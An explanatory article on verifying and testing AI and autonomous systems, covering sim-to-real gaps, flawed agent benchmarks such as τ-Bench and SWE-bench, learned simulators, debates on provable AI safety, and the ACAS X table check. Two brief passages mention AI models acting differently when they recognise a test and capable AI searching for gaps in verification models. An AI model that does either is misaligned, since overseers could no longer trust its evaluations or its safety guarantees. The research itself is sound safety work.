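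VerifAI's search methods range from random sampling to global optimisation. In this study it only sampled from the program's distribution, so the choice of scenario mainly determined which situations were tested. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2 percent violated the property. Most of these violations formed one cluster, but others occurred when the pedestrian set off late, and Fremont and colleagues saw no simple rule that a few hand-picked tests could have revealed.

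*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses another such language, OpenSCENARIO. A program in either language also records what the engineer varied. Anyone who reads the Scenic program can see that the pedestrian always walks in a straight line at the same speed.

### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont and colleagues repeated some of their simulated tests at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, to see whether the results held for a real car. Their simulation was a detailed copy of part of this site, built from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system, and a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day doing around 25 runs.

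They chose seven simulated cases. Two had been unsafe, three had been safe but were similar to unsafe ones, and two had been safe by a wide margin. The results on the track were:

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 |
| Safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 | 14 (93.3%) |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. The exception in the second row was one of the cases similar to unsafe ones. In simulation the car had kept 5.85 metres away, but in one track run it came within 1.94 metres.

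These results support using simulation to choose tests. If random scenes were unsafe as rarely on the track as in the simulator, eight random track runs would have had only a 15 percent chance of producing at least one failure. But the sample is small, so five out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent, and the study covers only one scenario and one car.

The probable causes of the six unsafe runs are better evidence for the wider argument. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four it seems to have planned badly, typically by switching between yielding and overtaking. A proof that assumed the car always knew where the pedestrian was could not have found the detection failure. But nobody tried to prove this car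 safe in a simpler model, so the study doesn't show which method would have found more faults.

A comparison of simulated and real track tests shows that the simulator could not have supported a guarantee. Fremont and colleagues reran four of the track tests in simulation, using the pedestrian timings they had recorded, and measured the largest deviation between the car's real and simulated paths. If such deviations never exceed a known limit, a run that is safe in simulation by more than that limit must also be safe in reality. But the average deviations were between 5 and 11 metres or seconds, and none of the seven cases had been safe by more than 3.45 metres. Even running the same simulation five times gave different results, because of variation in Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

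### Missed failures and false alarms

More recently, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured the gap by testing two driving systems with a small car in two rooms. The modular system found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them. The end-to-end system was a single neural network that turned camera images into steering and speed. Each drove in full simulation, in reality, and in *mixed reality*, where the real car moved around a real room and software added virtual obstacles to its sensor data.

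| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, same course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator was wrong in both directions, and in the first three tests its results would have badly misled an engineer. To find out why, the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed every run in both simulation and reality, so the simulator had failed to reveal errors in perception. This fits the success of mixed reality, which keeps the real sensor data. The numbers are again small, and results from a toy-sized car in a laboratory may not hold for a full-sized one in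 traffic.

Missed failures are worse than false alarms because engineers can expose a false alarm by repeating the run on a test track, but a missed failure leaves them no failing run to repeat. A sound abstraction can produce false alarms, but it cannot miss a failure that exists in the detailed model. A simulator has no such guarantee, however realistic it looks.

Most research on the gap between simulation and reality doesn't establish how the gap affects test results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 94 percent reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies combined different kinds of measure, such as the accuracy of the sensor data and the number of crashes. A study that makes simulated camera images more realistic may therefore not show whether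 the simulated car fails in the same places as a real one.

Practitioners from several companies describe similar problems in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). They judge a simulator by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose, and they report trouble with reflections, materials and missing objects. One noted that the neural network in the driving software may also behave differently after engineers compress it to fit a vehicle's computer.

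### Faulty environments for software agents

Developers usually test language-model agents in simulated software, such as an airline's booking system with a fictional customer. A program called a *grader* then decides whether the agent succeeded. The environment or the grader can still be wrong, even though the simulation doesn't have to model physical details such as reflections or tyres.

The customer-service benchmark τ-Bench includes airline tasks that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent based on GPT-4o.

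The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), introduced separate checks on the database, the agent's messages and its actions. Yet in *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that doing nothing earned full marks on 23 of *τ²-Bench*'s 146 airline and banking tasks. They also created flawed solutions by removing a step from correct ones or slightly changing a value. On another 33 tasks, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing, but it caught only about half of these flawed solutions.

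Sometimes the grader doesn't run at all. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a general-purpose agent trailed one built for τ-Bench by 13 percentage points on airline tasks that involved the database. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general agent often finished without triggering that ending. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL had graded only 51 percent of the general agent's conversations and stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest by the same rule, the agent's score rose from 30 to 43 percent and the gap disappeared.

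Most of that rise came from tasks where the database only had to stay unchanged, so the corrected score still includes credit that an agent could earn by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change to the database, the score rose from 28 to 33 percent. In this smaller group, 23 conversations contained the correct change but counted as failures. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added a warning to the leaderboard, but left the old numbers in place.

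False failures are common elsewhere too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software, and judged that 15.3 percent had been wrongly recorded as failures. In most of these, the grader had rejected a valid solution. In others, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. They didn't examine recorded successes, so the audit can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores were too low.

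Coding benchmarks have the same problem. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of the benchmark that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered only this subset, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit, which estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some of its tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others let incomplete solutions pass.

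In the widest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7 percent of the tasks. The agent makes mistakes, so the exact share of flawed tasks is uncertain. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and changed the models' ranking. The share of flagged tasks was lowest in mathematics benchmarks, at 13.2 percent, and highest in safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2 percent. Wang and colleagues link such high rates to complicated environments and grading.

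### What a precise specification would have caught

Many of these faults violate requirements that an engineer could have written down and checked in advance. HAL's missing grades violate

G(ended → F graded)

which means that whenever a conversation has ended, the grader eventually runs. For this to work, *ended* has to include every way in which an agent can stop, because HAL's fault was that its own definition of an ending was too narrow. The impossible battery task violates a requirement that at least one run must pass. A contract for refusing a ticket change could require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer that it can't be changed, as well as leave the database alone. An agent that did nothing would then fail.

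Other faults arise because people write the instructions, the environment and the grader separately, and the three don't match. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) generates all three from one formal specification. In a typical task, an agent has to order supplies for customers at the lowest cost while meeting every deadline. A solver finds the lowest possible cost or rejects the task as impossible. The grader then accepts any final state that obeys the rules and matches this cost, so an agent can choose either of two equally cheap suppliers.

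Rana and Ivanov built 300 tasks this way from about 40 hours of work with business-software experts. On every task, an agent that did nothing scored zero and the solver's own solution received full marks. Both checks are simple, and Zhang and colleagues' results show how many τ²-Bench tasks would have failed the do-nothing check.

A shared specification can still be wrong about the business. If the expert forgets that a supplier closes in August, the instructions, the solution and the grader will all include the same impossible delivery. The programs that turn the specification into instructions or database entries can also contain errors. Rana and Ivanov therefore recommend independent checks of the specification, though an engineer who finds a mistake can correct it once and regenerate every affected task.

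A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, even if the grader is perfect. Realism therefore matters more for testing than for a proof that covers all of the model's behaviour.

### Learned simulators

Building a realistic environment by hand is slow, so robotics researchers increasingly train neural networks to simulate one. Such a network, called a *learned simulator*, predicts the camera image from which the robot chooses each action. It is a black box, which puts it at level 1 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking.

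Learned simulators can already compare robot policies with little computing time. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a learned simulator for a total of 100 hours on a graphics processor. Their ranking closely matched a leaderboard based on real robots, and the match improved as the number and variety of trials increased. Simulators vary widely in quality. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six of them, but these measure agreement with a conventional simulator, which itself differs from reality.

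A good ranking isn't enough for a safety claim. Suppose three robots fail in 10, 20 and 30 percent of real trials, and a simulator puts the figures at 1, 11 and 21 percent. The correlation is perfect, but the best robot fails ten times as often as the simulator predicts. Real simulators make errors of this kind, though usually smaller ones. Robots scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), and both simulators compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), the simulators at first underestimated the robots, and further training on real data raised one simulator's correlation to 0.87. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a simulator should preserve success rates and the pattern of risks as well as the ranking.

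Searching for failures makes the problem harder. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to predict what would happen if visibility got worse for a particular car. A search makes this kind of change. It also tends to push conditions towards unusual combinations, for which the simulator probably had little training data. The failures it finds there may be artefacts of the simulator, and it may miss real ones.

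A 2026 proposal from Stanford Law School, *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, argues that whoever deploys a system must first show that the learned environment is valid for its intended use. A simulator might be good enough to compare two warehouse robots but not to certify either as safe around people. The proposal also calls for real-world tests before deployment, records of which simulator version the developers used, and protection against attackers who tamper with the training data. Checking the simulator first is sensible because an error in a shared simulator can spread to every system trained or certified in it. The proposal doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

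Suppose engineers take a random sample of 1,000 runs that a simulator classified as safe, repeat them with a real robot and see no failures. By the 3/*n* bound, up to 0.3 percent of the runs the simulator classifies as safe could still be unsafe in reality. The engineers could lower that figure by repeating more of the runs with the robot, but not by running the simulator millions more times.

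## The case against relying on proofs about models

Engineers can check a robot simulator by repeating some of its runs with a real robot, but some of the models that AI safety proofs would need are much harder to check or even to write. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term, because proofs are about systems of symbols, while the threats are in the physical and social world. He was criticizing Dalrymple and colleagues' framework and an earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. He still expects verification to keep improving cars, drones and the software that runs power plants.

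Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a property checker to search every state in the design of a computer that guided the landing. The search could rule out design errors, but not a short circuit or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 percent.

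Dickson also points out that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it cannot crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Omohundro accepts that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but thinks AI will remove many of them. In 2024 he reported a forecast that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and AI systems have since passed that level. Dickson conceded that AI might soon help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with models. He was too pessimistic about software, since the agents that verified Signal's code also wrote a formal model of the processor. But engineers designed the processor and documented how it works, and nobody has such documentation for a human cell.

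### Deciding whether a DNA sequence is harmful

Dickson's main example is the DNA machine in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, for which an AI system must show that the risk from each sequence stays below a bound. A DNA or RNA sequence can do harm in several ways, and he argues that precisely predicting even one of them would require simulating the whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

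A perfect simulator would also need data on the body's initial state. Researchers at Google have mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. The whole brain is about a million times larger, so mapping it at the same level of detail would take about a million times as much storage. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physics alone. They suggest inferring these facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. Dickson answers that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

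Society is at least as hard to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so a modeller who wants to know whether it will mislead people can't tell whose minds to model. "Misleading" is also hard to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark proposed a machine that provably makes no sequence without a biosafety board's digital signature of approval, not one that works out which sequences are harmful. The environment model then has to describe signatures and hardware, but no biology.

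This answers Dickson's objection for one kind of device. It doesn't help with the bound on each sequence's risk that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The board still has to judge the biology with incomplete knowledge, and the proof only ensures that the machine obeys the board. Researchers who need a new sequence would have to wait for the board to review it.

### Does it help to know the laws of physics?

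Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules. Omohundro disagrees about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so the chemistry of life is well within that range.

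Even if Carroll is right, the objections about initial conditions and computation remain. A forecaster still has to observe the current state, as with the cleaner's bucket in the corridor, and then calculate what follows from it.

Omohundro has a better answer, which is that a proof often needs no forecast. He gives the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, which obeys

*m d²x/dt² = −kx*

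where *m* is the mass, *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *x* is the distance from the resting position. An engineer could simulate the motion step by step, or could prove that the total energy *E = ½mv² + ½kx²* never changes. Since *½mv²* can't be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). If *k* is 200 newtons per metre and *E* is at most 1 joule, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting position. The engineer doesn't need to know where the weight started or how fast it was moving, only that its energy was no more than 1 joule.

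Where a bound like this exists, it deals with both of Dickson's objections. The proof about the robot and the walking person worked the same way, with a limit on walking speed instead of energy. But nobody knows of an easily measured quantity that separates harmful sequences from harmless ones.

Bounds can also be too loose to be useful. Omohundro illustrates this with *x − x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. A simple method that treats the two terms separately gives bounds of −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. More sophisticated provers avoid this by tracking how quantities are related, which is a much larger task in a living cell.

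### Stacks of models and determined attackers

Engineers usually work with models at a higher level than particle physics. Omohundro describes these models as a stack in which each layer justifies the one above. Chip designers, for example, use a digital model of a circuit. That model rests on a model of the physical layout, which rests on electrodynamics and the physics of materials. If the layout follows certain design rules, the chip behaves as the digital model predicts.

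The stack is a good reason to trust models of things that people have designed. But as Omohundro says, engineers get their models and parameters partly from experiments, so the stack isn't a chain of proofs. Biology also has layers, from molecules to organs, but nobody designed them to be separable, and a change to one molecule can kill the whole organism.

The separation sometimes fails even in chips. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring rows flip. The digital model doesn't include this effect, so a proof in that model can't rule it out, and attackers have used it to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro wants a formal model of the memory chip's electrodynamics, along with software that rewrites programs so that they never access memory in a dangerous pattern.

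He concludes that the accuracy a model needs depends on the adversary. Less accurate models are often enough against ordinary people, but a powerful AI system would search for gaps between the layers. He is right, but his point partly supports Dickson, because the threats that worry both of them most involve very capable adversaries and so require the most detailed models. Omohundro's approach is most promising for small devices, such as a memory chip or a lock, where engineers could perhaps model everything an attacker can reach.

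The buyer also has to know that such a device matches the design in the proof. Dickson notes that a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit would make the proof irrelevant, and that people who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Omohundro and Tegmark propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys. Such hardware could expose tampering after the device leaves the factory, but the buyer would still have to inspect the factory or trust it. Rival states therefore couldn't rely on a proof certificate alone.

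### Does a model only move the problem?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, argues that the guaranteed-safety framework moves the problem instead of solving it, because a sceptic who doubted that the AI system was safe now has to be convinced that the environment model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the effort on *threat modelling*, which means listing the dangers people are concerned about and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

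Replacing a problem with another can be worthwhile if the new one is easier to solve. For the corridor robot, the proof replaces the question of whether the robot is safe with the question of whether its risk per slow step is below 0.00336, and its owners can measure that risk. For the DNA machine, the new question is whether a model of human biology is accurate, which is no easier to answer than the original.

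Threat modelling has a similar weakness, since people can leave a danger off a list as easily as out of a model. But it takes little time, and it can include dangers that nobody knows how to formalise. Someone who spent an afternoon asking what could go wrong in Delgrange's warehouse would probably think of the forklifts. They wouldn't learn from the list that three fast steps carry a 5.9 percent risk of a fall, so a developer has reason to do threat modelling first and then formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds himself wants to keep formal verification as one of several methods.

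He also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Omohundro largely agrees, and would instead require the AI system to produce a simpler program or control policy with a proof that it is safe. He says an AI system that can't do this should not act in a dangerous setting, because systems without proofs will probably have vulnerabilities and powerful AI will probably find them.

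If Omohundro is right that a proof is necessary and Dickson is right that none will be available soon, nobody should use powerful AI in dangerous settings for now. Dickson instead concludes that researchers should look elsewhere for safety methods. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, developers would go on using systems without proofs, and somebody would have to deal with the risks.

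### Can anyone specify harm?

A verifier with a perfect environment model would still need a safety property to check. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete if what counts as harm is settled outside the specification. Young's later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), states the result in terms of information theory. Let *O* be the truth about whether something is harmful, and let *S* be the specification's verdict. The *entropy* H(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. The *mutual information* I(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. For an external concept with H(*O*) > 0, the theorem is

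I(*O*; *S*) < H(*O*)

In other words, the verdict always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful.

Young derives this from the *data processing inequality*, which implies that processing data can't add information about their source, and from the assumption that harm is external to the specification. That inequality alone gives only "less than or equal to". Since I(*O*; *S*) equals H(*O*) minus the uncertainty about *O* that remains after the verdict, "strictly less than" holds exactly when the specification leaves some cases unsettled. The theorem therefore has to assume that harm is external in a sense strong enough to guarantee unsettled cases, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

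That assumption is plausible for harm in general. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which develops a formal definition, calls the results of earlier philosophical attempts to define harm a mess. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a causal definition as a starting point. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. But the modeller has to supply the default. A robot that delivers medicine an hour late has harmed the patient if the default is prompt delivery, but not if the default is no delivery.

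Young also proves that a simplified version of checking one's own interpretation of instructions is NP-complete, and infers that an AI system can't exhaustively check its compliance with complex rules. But a consistent interpretation is easy to check once someone has found it. The guaranteed-safety framework relies on the same difference in difficulty between finding a proof and checking one.

### What the result means for narrow properties

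The theorem doesn't apply to a property such as "no collision" if a collision means that the distance between the robot and a person reaches zero. Whether this happens varies from run to run, so H(*O*) is above zero, but the distance fully determines the outcome, so I(*O*; *S*) equals H(*O*). A proof might still fail for a separate reason, which is that the environment model is wrong. Young recommends narrow properties of this kind, in the form of hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that, like a circuit breaker, would work whatever the software did.

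The result does give a reason not to equate "no collision" with "no harm". Omohundro notes that attackers could take control of many self-driving cars and block the roads. Every car could keep a safe distance from the others while an ambulance was stuck behind them. Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues write in *Risk of What?* (2025) that safety engineers have worked for decades to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. Governments and researchers now want AI safety to cover more, including the ways AI systems reinforce systemic harms. Young's argument applies much more strongly to systemic harms than to collisions.

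A specification of harm can be incomplete by the theorem's standard and still be safe, because the theorem measures how much information is lost, and the errors may all consist of forbidding harmless actions. Suppose half the actions an agent might propose are harmful, so that H(*O*) is 1 bit. A rule that classifies 90 percent of the harmful actions and 90 percent of the harmless ones correctly provides 0.53 bits of information about harm, but allows a tenth of the harmful actions. A stricter rule that forbids all the harmful actions and half the harmless ones provides only 0.31 bits. Young proposes I(*O*; *S*)/H(*O*) as a measure of alignment, and by that measure the stricter rule is worse.

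*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. Omohundro thinks coarse constraints are enough to prevent existential disasters, though people will eventually want finer ones. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to treat ambiguity in a statement as uncertainty, so that a hazardous reading raises the estimated risk. This works only if the Predictor includes that reading among the possibilities.

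*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related theorem, which gives the minimum information a written reward function must contain about the true one to be safe. The minimum depends partly on how reliably a fully informed agent could bring about each outcome. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one fall is bad reveals nothing about the next. Real harms resemble each other, so a real specification might need less information. The theorem also concerns goals that an agent pursues, not limits on speed or distance.

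Omohundro and his critics agree that a guarantee about the physical world depends on the model used to prove it. Much of their disagreement is about three factual questions: how quickly proofs get harder as models gain detail, how useful a guarantee is when its model is wrong, and whether a capable agent will exploit what the specification leaves out.

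## How much detail a model needs, and what detail costs the proof

A safety proof carries over to the real environment if the environment model is a sound abstraction of it:

behaviours of the environment ⊆ behaviours of the model

A model can cause false alarms if it allows behaviours that the real environment can't produce, and it can hide real failures if it leaves out behaviours that the environment can produce. Engineers can reduce both problems by adding detail, but a more detailed model usually takes longer to verify, and the computation needed can grow so fast that no computer could finish the proof. In practice, they look for the least detailed model that still includes every real behaviour and lets the proof succeed.

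### State explosion

The corridor robot's MDP has eight states. If the model also tracks whether the floor is wet, the battery's charge on a ten-level scale, and a person who may be in any of seven cells or absent, it has 8 × 2 × 10 × 8 = 1,280 states. With ten people instead of one, it has about 172 billion. This growth, called *state explosion*, occurs because every new variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take.

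An industrial example is the advice table of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for airliners. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the advice at every point in the table. Seven quantities define a point:

| Quantity | Number of values |
|---|---|
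| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | 45 |
| Own vertical speed | 25 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 25 |
| Previous advice, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| Direction of the relative motion | 37 |

None of these numbers is large, but their product is 648,591,384,375. A follow-up study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports that checking the table took about eight days on ten machines with 48 cores each. At the same speed, a grid with twice as many values for each of the six numerical quantities would take about 17 months. A second nearby aircraft would add five quantities and lengthen the check to about 17 million years.

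### Limits that faster computers cannot remove

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that a computer can find the best policy for a finite MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a polynomial-time method can still take too long for a model with many variables.

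Planning is much harder when the agent can't observe its state. It then has to act on its *belief*, the probability it gives to each possible state, and even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that without a limit on the number of steps the problem is *undecidable*, which means no algorithm can tell for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability.

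Reachability, the question of whether a system can ever enter a given state, is also undecidable in general for hybrid systems. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya showed in 1995 that this holds even when the continuous motion is quite simple. A continuous variable can have unlimited digits, so a hybrid system can use one as memory and imitate any computer program. An algorithm that solved reachability for all hybrid systems could then decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

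These theorems rule out a method that works for every model, but a proof about a particular model may still be possible. People have proved many hybrid systems safe by finding the right invariant themselves.

### What a coarser model costs

The usual way around these limits is to use a coarser sound abstraction, but this causes false alarms, which can build up quickly. Suppose a verifier tracks a robot by drawing a box around all its possible positions. At each step, the motion turns this region by 45 degrees, and the verifier draws a new upright box around the result. If the first box is a square with an area of 1, the next box has an area of 2. Each step starts from the whole of the previous box, so after ten steps the box has an area of 1,024, while the robot's true possible positions still cover an area of 1. If the box touches an obstacle, the verifier reports a possible collision, even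 though the robot may be far from the obstacle.

Real tools limit this growth but don't eliminate it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compared two sound methods on a simulated rover that had to avoid one obstacle. The popular tool NNV, which tracks sets of states much as in the box example, flagged a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the paper's own method did. Since the paper's method is also sound, at least roughly half to two-thirds of the region NNV flagged was false alarms. The paper's method solves an equation over a grid of states, so it suffers from state explosion instead. With 100 values per variable, adding a fourth variable raises the number of grid points from one million to 100 million.

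### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The FAA designed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that all large passenger aircraft must carry. Both systems advise pilots only on vertical movement, with instructions such as "Do Not Climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". TCAS has prevented many collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

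The designers of ACAS X wrote an MDP with probabilities for how two aircraft may climb, descend or turn. The model gives a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also gives a small penalty for each piece of advice, because needless alerts disturb pilots. A computer calculated the expected score of each piece of advice at each point in the table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between nearby points and picks the advice with the best score.

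The table is therefore optimal on average in the MDP, which moves in discrete steps. It may still contain bad advice for particular encounters, and a check in the same MDP would share the MDP's errors, so Jeannin and colleagues built a separate environment model.

### Checking the table in a second model

Their model is a hybrid system in which both aircraft move continuously. The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed, but its vertical acceleration is nondeterministic. The pilot may take a few seconds to react to advice, and during that time may accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity. The pilot then complies by accelerating at a quarter of gravity or more. The model gives ACAS X the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.

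For each piece of advice, the researchers worked out a *safe region*, the set of encounters in which a pilot who follows that advice can't have a near mid-air collision. If the advice is to climb, one only has to consider the lowest path that complies with it. The intruder is safe below this path if, at every future time *t*,

|*r* − *r*ᵥ*t*| > 500 or *h* < *h*ₙ(*t*) − 100

Here *r* is the horizontal distance in feet, *r*ᵥ is the closing speed, *h* is the intruder's initial height relative to the pilot's aircraft, and *h*ₙ(*t*) is how far the aircraft on its lowest path has risen relative to the intruder. The condition requires the intruder to be more than 100 feet below the pilot's aircraft whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. The researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that advice that meets such conditions never leads to a near mid-air collision in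 the model.

The condition covers every future moment, so testing it directly 648 billion times would be awkward. The researchers therefore derived a formula that needs only arithmetic on the current distances and speeds, and proved it equivalent to the condition. They derived it by hand from the geometry because existing algorithms for such derivations would have taken too long.

They then compared the formula with the table. With a three-second delay before the pilot complies, 97.7 percent of the points were either safe or had no available advice that met the conditions. The other 2.3 percent, or 15,160,434,734 points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the conditions but some other advice met them. With an immediate response, 2.4 percent of the points were counterexamples.

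The 97.7 percent isn't a safety rate, because it includes hopeless encounters. The 2016 study counted between 10 and 14 billion of these, depending on its assumptions about the pilot. The 2.3 percent isn't a failure rate either, because it is a share of the points in a table, and many of those points describe encounters that hardly ever occur.

### The "Do Not Climb" counterexample

In one counterexample, the two aircraft fly towards each other from 4,000 feet apart and close at 180 feet per second. The intruder starts 1,200 feet higher and descends at 50 feet per second, while the pilot's aircraft climbs at 50 feet per second. If neither pilot acts, the aircraft reach the same height after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 feet apart. They pass each other 22 seconds after the start, with the climbing aircraft more than 1,000 feet above the other.

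The table's advice is "Do Not Climb", which turns a safe crossing into a near mid-air collision if the pilot responds immediately with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The aircraft levels off after about six seconds, 155 feet above its starting height, while the intruder keeps descending towards it. After 19.4 seconds the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and about 70 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. When they pass, the vertical gap is 67 feet.

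Jeannin and colleagues reported the case to the ACAS X team, who traced it mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet. In 2015 the team was improving the part of the system that makes these estimates. The case is good evidence that a second environment model can expose faults in a system optimised using the first. However, according to the 2016 study, the developers had also found a very similar "Do Not Climb" case through simulation, so the case doesn't show that a proof was needed to find the fault.

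### What the simplifications cost

Some of the model's simplifications cause false alarms. The first version assumed that the pilot would follow the initial advice forever, but the real system updates its advice every second. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it only if necessary, so later advice would have resolved many of the 15 billion counterexamples. Even the "Do Not Climb" case leads to a near mid-air collision only if no better advice follows in time.

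Jeannin and colleagues (2016) therefore extended the model to accept advice that a later instruction could still correct. With a three-second delay, and accelerations of up to a third of gravity during that delay, the number of counterexamples fell by about 98 percent, from 14.95 billion to 278 million. The extra detail required a longer formula and a much harder proof.

The number of remaining counterexamples depends heavily on what the model lets the pilot do. With a five-second delay, the researchers found 32 million if the pilot hardly accelerates before complying, and 899 million if the pilot may accelerate at up to half of gravity. They note that the second assumption may be unrealistic, but a modeller who allows it out of caution has 28 times as many counterexamples to investigate.

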